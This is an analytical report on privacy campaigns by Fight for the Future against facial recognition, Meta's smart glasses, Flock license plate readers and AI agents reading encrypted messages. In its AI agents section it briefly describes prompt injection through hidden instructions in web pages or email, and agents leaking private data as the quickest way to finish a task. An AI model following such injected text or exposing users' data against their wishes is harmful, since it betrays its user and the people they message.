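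The Garden's spokesperson told Lane that people have always recognized each other's faces and that the process is now electronic. But no doorman could memorize the staff of every law firm suing his employer. The software also identified the mother correctly, so greater accuracy would not have helped her. The Garden is therefore a better example than Rite Aid for a group that wants facial recognition banned no matter how well it works.

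The table compares the county law with the city bill. Its sources are Erie County's *COUNTY EXECUTIVE POLONCARZ SIGNS BIOMETRICS BILL INTO LAW*, Colligan Law's *Erie County, N.Y. Enacts New Customer Biometrics Law for Business Establishments* and Lane's account of the bill.

| | Erie County law | New York City bill |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids | Collecting, storing or selling customers' biometric data | Identifying or verifying customers by face, iris, voice, fingerprint or gait; selling or sharing the data |
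| Leaves out | Government, financial institutions, people's own devices, ordinary cameras, data that other laws require | Scans of people who are not customers |
| Penalty | $1,000 a day for continued collection after a warning; up to $5,000 a day for failing to delete data | Customers can sue for up to $5,000 per intentional or reckless violation |
| Status | In force since June 5, 2026 | Still before the Council in mid-November 2026 |

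The word "verifying" extends the city bill to one-to-one matching, so a stadium could not offer a face scan in place of a ticket, even to fans who wanted it. The bill would also let customers sue without waiting for an agency to act.

By August the bill had 28 sponsors on the 51-member Council and the support of the mayor's administration. It also needs the backing of Speaker Julie Menin, who had not endorsed it. Mayor Zohran Mamdani personally endorsed the bill in November, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), another coalition member. Later that month the Council banned surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to set individual prices, but S.T.O.P. was still calling for a vote on face recognition.

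### Meta's smart glasses

Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million pairs of camera-equipped Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses in 2025. On February 13, 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta was developing a feature called Name Tag that would identify people in front of the wearer. An internal memo proposed launching it in a "dynamic political environment", when critics would be busy with other matters. The same day, EPIC (2026) asked the FTC and state authorities to intervene.

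Within three weeks of the Times report, Fight for the Future published a *Safety Advisory* urging family businesses, schools, hospitals and places of worship to ban the glasses and put up signs at their entrances. Holland described a stranger who approaches a child at an arcade already knowing the names of the child's parents. The group supplied posters, a script for calling store managers and a pledge for businesses to sign.

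The advisory called the product "facial recognition glasses", although Meta had not released the feature, Name Tag. It also warned of internet searches for a child's face. Harvard students had shown in 2024 that this was possible by pairing the glasses with a separate commercial search tool, so stopping Name Tag would not remove the danger. A built-in feature would still matter, because it would give the ability to millions of people who would never have combined the tools themselves.

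Two coalition letters followed. On March 31 the Consumer Federation of America and UltraViolet Action led 64 groups in writing to Congress, enforcement agencies and both companies (Consumer Federation of America, *Over 60 Civil Society Groups Oppose Meta’s Plan to Integrate Facial Recognition*, 2026). On April 13 the ACLU (2026) and 74 other groups, including Fight for the Future, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked Meta to promise never to put face recognition in any wearable device and to disclose its dealings with police and immigration agencies. They argued that no opt-out or design change could make the feature safe, because a wearer cannot get consent from everyone on a subway car.

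Meta answered that month that it would take a very thoughtful approach if it ever used the technology. But WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed on June 4 that parts of Name Tag had been in Meta's companion app since January. People have downloaded the app more than 50 million times. The inactive code could turn faces into templates and compare them with a database on the wearer's phone. It also stored cropped images of faces that it failed to recognize. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the feature "does not exist". The next day Meta released a version of the app in which WIRED found only a few fragments of the code.

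Given the timing, WIRED's report is by far the most likely cause, though Meta has not explained the removal and may have planned it earlier. In *VICTORY*, a post for the EFF, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credit both the report and the public outcry. Before WIRED found the code, the Times had revealed the plan and the two coalitions had organized the opposition, which probably made the discovery more embarrassing for Meta. Fight for the Future contributed one of 75 signatures and ran its own campaign aimed at businesses. There is no public count of the businesses that signed the pledge, and no evidence that the pledge influenced Meta.

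The campaign is hardest on disabled people. Blind people already use smart glasses to read signs and menus aloud, and a feature that names an approaching friend could be more useful to them than to anyone else. The Times reported that Meta had considered introducing Name Tag at a conference for the blind, but the company would not tell WIRED whether it was building the feature for blind users.

The pledge in Fight for the Future's *Ban Meta Ray-Bans & All Surveillance Glasses* says that if people use the glasses as assistance devices, "this should be communicated", and asks everyone else to take them off. Disabled customers can therefore keep theirs on, but they have to explain themselves to a store employee each time. The pledge does not address people whose smart glasses have prescription lenses and who may not have another pair with them. The April letter makes no exception for disabled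 users.

Meta has made no public promise to abandon Name Tag. It shut down face recognition on Facebook in 2021, citing "growing societal concerns", but within five years was building it into an app for glasses. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a Meta patent, newly published in August 2026, for a system, such as its glasses, that would identify people by their faces and assemble video highlights of an evening. Companies usually apply for patents long before publication and never build many of the inventions, so the patent does not show that Meta resumed work after June.

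## Extending the campaign to license plate readers, AI agents and AI law

In 2025 Fight for the Future opened a national campaign against Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that sells license plate readers. These cameras record passing vehicles' plates, along with the time and place, in a searchable database. A store that promises not to scan faces can still use them to record every car in its parking lot. The group wants a nationwide ban on the readers, as it does on face recognition. In 2026 it extended its campaigning to AI agents, which act on a user's device or accounts as well as answering questions.

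### How a plate reader network works

A Flock camera photographs each passing vehicle, and software reads the plate. It also records the make, color, bumper stickers and even scratches, so police can search for a car without knowing its plate number. If the plate is on a "hot list" of wanted vehicles, the system alerts police (Fortune, 2026). The system also stores records of all other cars, so an officer can later look up where a car has been.

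A police department that buys the cameras can share its records with departments across its state or the country. Officers elsewhere can then search those records, typically without a warrant, according to 404 Media's *Home Depot and Lowe's Share Data From Hundreds of AI Cameras*. Flock says more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology, according to Michigan Public's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026).

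Officers can search license plate cameras far from where they work. Wimbish writes in the American Prospect that Texas police searched 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. Officers have to enter a reason for each search, but some just type "investigation", which makes the searches very hard to audit.

Flock says that ICE has no contract with it and no direct access to its cameras, but ICE can still get results if a local officer runs the search. Gideon Epstein of the ACLU of Massachusetts told Wimbish that Flock's audit records contained hundreds of searches explicitly about immigration. Police in San Francisco and Austin got around their cities' face recognition rules in much the same way.

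Flock says its plate readers do not use face recognition. Fight for the Future treats the two technologies alike because its argument about scale, that software makes it easy to record where everyone goes, applies to both. The ACLU's *Get The Flock Out* puts the share of scanned cars linked to any crime below 1%. Nearly all of the database therefore concerns drivers whom police have no reason to look for, though any camera on a public road would mostly record innocent people.

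A license plate identifies a car rather than its driver, and people can leave a car at home, unlike a face. But in much of the United States it is hard to get to work without driving, and the law requires drivers to display their plates.

### Ring and the city contracts

In October 2025 Flock and Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, announced a plan to connect their services, which would have let police using Flock ask Ring owners for footage. Fight for the Future responded with "No Ring for ICE", a Halloween campaign with printable door hangers. It urged owners to turn off or remove their cameras, or at least to switch on end-to-end encryption, which lets only the owner's devices view the video.

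Ring canceled the plan on February 12, 2026, saying that the connection would have taken "significantly more time and resources than anticipated" and that no customer's video had ever reached Flock (Ring, 2026). Four days earlier, Ring had run a Super Bowl advertisement in which a network of its cameras finds a lost dog, and many viewers thought it was sinister. The advertised feature was unrelated to Flock, and Ring did not give the backlash as a reason for canceling (Fortune, 2026). The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) pointed to the backlash and to the senator's years of oversight.

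Ring's explanation may be true, but the timing makes the backlash the more likely cause. The Halloween campaign came more than three months earlier and probably helped mainly by making the partnership known before the advertisement aired. Ring gave up very little, because it had not launched the connection and it kept Community Requests, which police use to ask owners for video. After a shooting near Brown University in December 2025, seven neighbors used the feature to send police 168 videos, and Ring says one of them revealed a new witness. Fight for the Future issued another warning about Ring cameras in October 2026.

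Cities have been leaving Flock in much larger numbers. Fight for the Future's August 2026 statement, *Lowe's Home Improvement gets shunned in home state*, cited Secure Justice, a privacy nonprofit in Oakland, which had counted more than 130 cities. TechSpot reported 90 departures in August, four times as many as in July. By November 19 the total had passed 500, according to Fight for the Future's *New Scorecard* (2026). The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers, keeps a stricter list that leaves out pauses and changes of vendor.

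| Date in 2026 | Who counted | What the count covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Secure Justice, cited by the group | Cities that paused or ended contracts since 2025 | Over 130 |
| End of August | Secure Justice, cited by TechSpot | Cities and counties that dropped Flock since 2021 | 214 |
| October 22 | Institute for Justice | Local governments that canceled plate reader contracts | 284 |
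| November 19 | Secure Justice, cited by the group | Cities that canceled or paused contracts | Over 500 |

If each of the 500 cities represents one police department, about a tenth of Flock's police customers have canceled or paused. Some of them still record every car. Denver and Longmont, Colorado, for example, signed with competitors such as Axon, according to WNYC's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*. Officials can get around a campaign against a single company by switching to another, which is one reason the group also wants a federal ban.

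Many others pushed for these decisions. Local groups under the name DeFlock did much of the organizing, and reporters documented officers using the cameras to follow former partners. By the spring, the Institute for Justice had counted 16 cases of officers tracking people they were romantically interested in. The opposition is also far more bipartisan than support for the face recognition bills in Congress. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* describes new restrictions by the Republican state governments of Texas and Florida.

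Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Fortune (2026) that communities decide how widely to share their data and how long to keep it. In August the company cut its default storage period from 30 days to 7. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) calls this the most consequential of Flock's reforms but objects that it is optional. A shorter storage period limits searches of past data but does not affect live alerts.

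### Lowe's holds out

Lowe's, one of the two largest US hardware chains, is among Flock's biggest commercial customers. In August 2025, 404 Media published records showing that the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, where police had run the abortion search, could search cameras at 173 Lowe's stores around the country. Flock says that businesses own their data and that sharing is off until they turn it on, which would mean someone at Lowe's chose to give the sheriff access.

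In February 2026, New York City Comptroller Mark Levine asked Lowe's board for an independent review on behalf of the city's pension funds, which invest in the company (*Letter to Lowe's Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*, 2026). Fight for the Future's coalition sent its own letter in April, signed by about 40 organizations, including EFF, the teachers' union AFT and several DeFlock groups. They demanded that Lowe's end its contract with Flock and objected that police could get footage without a court order by stating that they had a "bona fide investigation". Lowe's did not reply, according to Fight for the Future.

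The AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, asked for much less. Its shareholder proposal called only for a report on the risks of sharing customers' data. Lowe's (2026) opposed it, telling shareholders that its privacy policies were already thorough, that many police requests are legally binding, and that a report would be costly and repeat existing disclosures. The board also said the company had met the AFL-CIO several times and had rewritten its privacy statement, including the part about police. The board did not say that the new statement limits what police can get, and no other change by Lowe's has come to light.

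Shareholders rejected the proposal on May 29. Lowe's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists 38.2 million shares for it and 380.8 million against, or about 9% in favor. Most shareholder proposals fail, but this one got about half the support of another voted on that day, which requested a report on plastic packaging and got about 18%. The result gives Lowe's little reason to worry about investor pressure on this issue.

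On the day of the vote, the group helped organize a protest outside a Lowe's in San Francisco. It reported "dozens" of people, while The Potrero View, a neighborhood newspaper, counted roughly two dozen who stayed about an hour. In August, people protested in North Carolina, where Lowe's has its headquarters, and in other states. Mark Spencer Williams, one of the North Carolina organizers, said he objected to Lowe's giving a state agency access without a warrant, but not to the company putting a camera on its own property. A warrant rule would satisfy him but not Fight for the Future.

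In September, 56 online creators wrote to the chief executives of Lowe's and Home Depot. They have more than 46 million followers combined, though that total must count many people more than once. They said they could not in good conscience send their audiences to either chain, according to Tech Times UK's *Influencers With 46M Followers Want Home Depot, Lowe's to Drop Flock* (2026). But the stores can operate without these creators, unlike festivals, which need musicians.

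Home Depot told Knutsson, a Fox News technology columnist, that it uses the cameras only to prevent theft and protect people, and does not give federal law enforcement access to them. The answer does not cover local police, who can pass on what they find. In Connecticut, some local departments have written agreements for continuous access to cameras at certain stores. The state recently barred police from using plate readers for immigration enforcement, but the law does not directly address store-owned cameras.

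The argument for the cameras is that they help catch thieves. Flock Safety's *Ongoing Retail Theft Suspects Caught With Help From Store's LPR Cameras* (2025) describes thieves who returned to a Lowe's in California the same day. The store gave police details of their vehicle, and officers found it. Moneywise's *Lowes and Home Depot's new AI-powered license plate readers* describes a larger case in which prosecutors charged members of an alleged ring with about 600 thefts from 71 stores, but it does not say that plate readers led to the arrests.

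The first of these cases needed only one store's camera and a call to the police, so it doesn't justify letting a sheriff in Texas search stores in other states. A theft ring that works across several counties is harder to catch without some sharing, but Lowe's could share records of particular cars after a theft and withhold the rest. Neither chain has shown publicly how many thefts its cameras help solve, or how many they would have helped solve under such a limit.

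By early December 2026 neither company had announced that it would drop Flock. The November scorecard lists nine of the ten large retailers surveyed, including these two, as using plate readers. Nearly all of the ten ignored the group's questions or answered only in part, so the group relied mostly on their published privacy notices. Six of the nine (Home Depot, Target, Costco, CVS, Walmart and Kroger) had made promises about face recognition and were in the good column of the group's 2021 scorecard on it.

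### AI agents and private messages

On March 12, 2026, the group launched AISnitches.org with an open letter to Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The campaign is about a limit of end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and receiver's devices read a message. The receiver's device has to decrypt the message to display it, so an AI agent that can see the screen or open the messaging app can read it too. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the company gets a copy that neither person meant to send it, even though the encryption worked as designed.

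The sender may never find out. If one in ten people independently chose to use such an agent, a chat group of 20 would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including at least one user. The leaders of the encrypted messaging app Signal have made the same argument, including in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk at a CCC hacker conference.

In a working paper published on March 31, Fight for the Future (2026) set out three concerns about AI agents. Agents need unusually large amounts of personal data. To book a holiday rental for friends, for example, an agent may need the user's messages, calendar, passwords and credit card. Access to this data makes agents attractive to hackers. One method of attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them. An agent may also give away private data because that is the quickest way to finish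 a task, even if its user would have refused.

According to the paper, federal and state laws touch on all three problems but do not protect people adequately. One gap is that federal wiretap law generally lets one person in a conversation consent to its recording, so a user can in effect agree on behalf of everyone who writes to them. In the letter, the group asks for a rule requiring everyone in a chat to consent before an agent sends the chat's contents to a server.

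At the launch, Fight for the Future (2026) claimed that most agents are designed to read and save everything on the user's screen and upload it to the cloud, generally with no way to exclude particular apps. It offered no survey of products as evidence. The letter's main example, Microsoft's Recall, fits only part of the claim. Recall takes regular screenshots so that users can search what they have seen. According to Microsoft, it is off until the user turns it on, keeps the screenshots encrypted on the computer and lets users exclude apps. Microsoft added some of these protections after an outcry in 2024. But Recall can still save messages from people who never agreed to it, and in 2025 Signal resorted to a copy-protection setting that blacks out its window in screenshots.

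OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, as released in July 2025, worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers. It therefore saw the sites it visited for the user, not the user's whole screen, but everything it saw was already in the cloud. The claim is too broad, although both products support the worry behind it.

Checking other agents is difficult. According to the Rochester Institute of Technology's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents*, its researchers built a tool that compares an agent's actions with its maker's privacy policy, and found terms such as "personal information" too vague to test. None of the six companies appears to have answered the letter publicly.

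Fight for the Future's *AI SNITCHES* calls for safeguards rather than a ban. It asks companies to process data on the user's device where possible, let users delete everything an agent has stored, pay for independent audits, and let any participant in a private chat shut agents out. Processing data on the device has a drawback, because the models that fit on a phone are weaker than those in a data center. Companies cannot meet one demand as written, which is to exempt data from subpoenas. They can only design a service so that they have nothing readable to hand over.

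### Positions on AI law

The group opposes federal preemption, in which a national law or rule overrides state laws on the same matter. It has a clear stake in this, since nearly all the legal limits on face recognition it has welcomed are local or state laws. Technology companies respond that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for small firms.

But preemption might also override some state laws that the group opposes. Several states require websites to check visitors' ages, and Fight for the Future has organized nearly a hundred groups against such checks. It argues that a site can identify children only by checking everyone, which can mean collecting identity documents or face scans from adults too. People looking for abortion information or support for gay and transgender teenagers may then avoid these sites.

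Supporters of age checks reply that shops have always asked for identification before selling alcohol, and that children should not lose this protection because a business is online. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites. Parents whose children died after being harmed online have campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act, which Fight for the Future calls censorship. The bill's sponsors point out that it would not explicitly require age verification, but opponents expect platforms to verify ages anyway to avoid liability.

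A California law passed in 2025 is one possible compromise. Whoever sets up a device enters the user's age, without providing an identity document, and apps receive only an age range. This protects anonymity much better than uploading a passport, but it depends on people entering the right age.

Instead of age checks, the group proposes strong privacy law and antitrust action to break up the largest technology companies. The antitrust goal is in tension with its demand that app developers be able to block AI agents in a way that users cannot override. Signal could use that power to protect its users, but Meta could use it to keep competitors' agents out of WhatsApp. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into a related policy, Meta's restrictions on rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp.

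After the heads of leading AI companies talked of pausing development, Greer responded on September 14, 2026, in Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). She said the public cannot trust "these self-interested billionaires" but should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. She called unregulated AI an existential threat to human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself", and mentioned military use and swarms of AI agents. She neither endorsed nor rejected a pause. She asked Congress for strict rules that would not undermine open source models or entrench the largest companies.

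In 2019 Greer called the industry's requests for face recognition rules a trap. She is still suspicious of rules that companies write for themselves, but she now wants AI regulated even though she thinks it might threaten humanity, while she wants face recognition banned as a threat to privacy. The difference is defensible if AI has many uses worth keeping and face recognition has few.

The exception for open source models is harder to defend. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave this as one reason to consider licensing the most capable models, so that a regulator could stop a dangerous one before release. Advocates of licensing can also answer the worry that it would entrench large firms, because a license could be required only above a high threshold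 of capability, which most small developers would never reach. An exemption for every open model, by contrast, would also cover large firms such as Meta whenever they published one.

Besides its general preference for open source software, the group has a practical reason to protect open models. It demands that agents process data on the user's own device, which is much easier with models that anyone can download and inspect. Small open models could stay below a licensing threshold, so the conflict is over the most powerful ones. Greer did not say what Congress should do if one of those proved dangerous.
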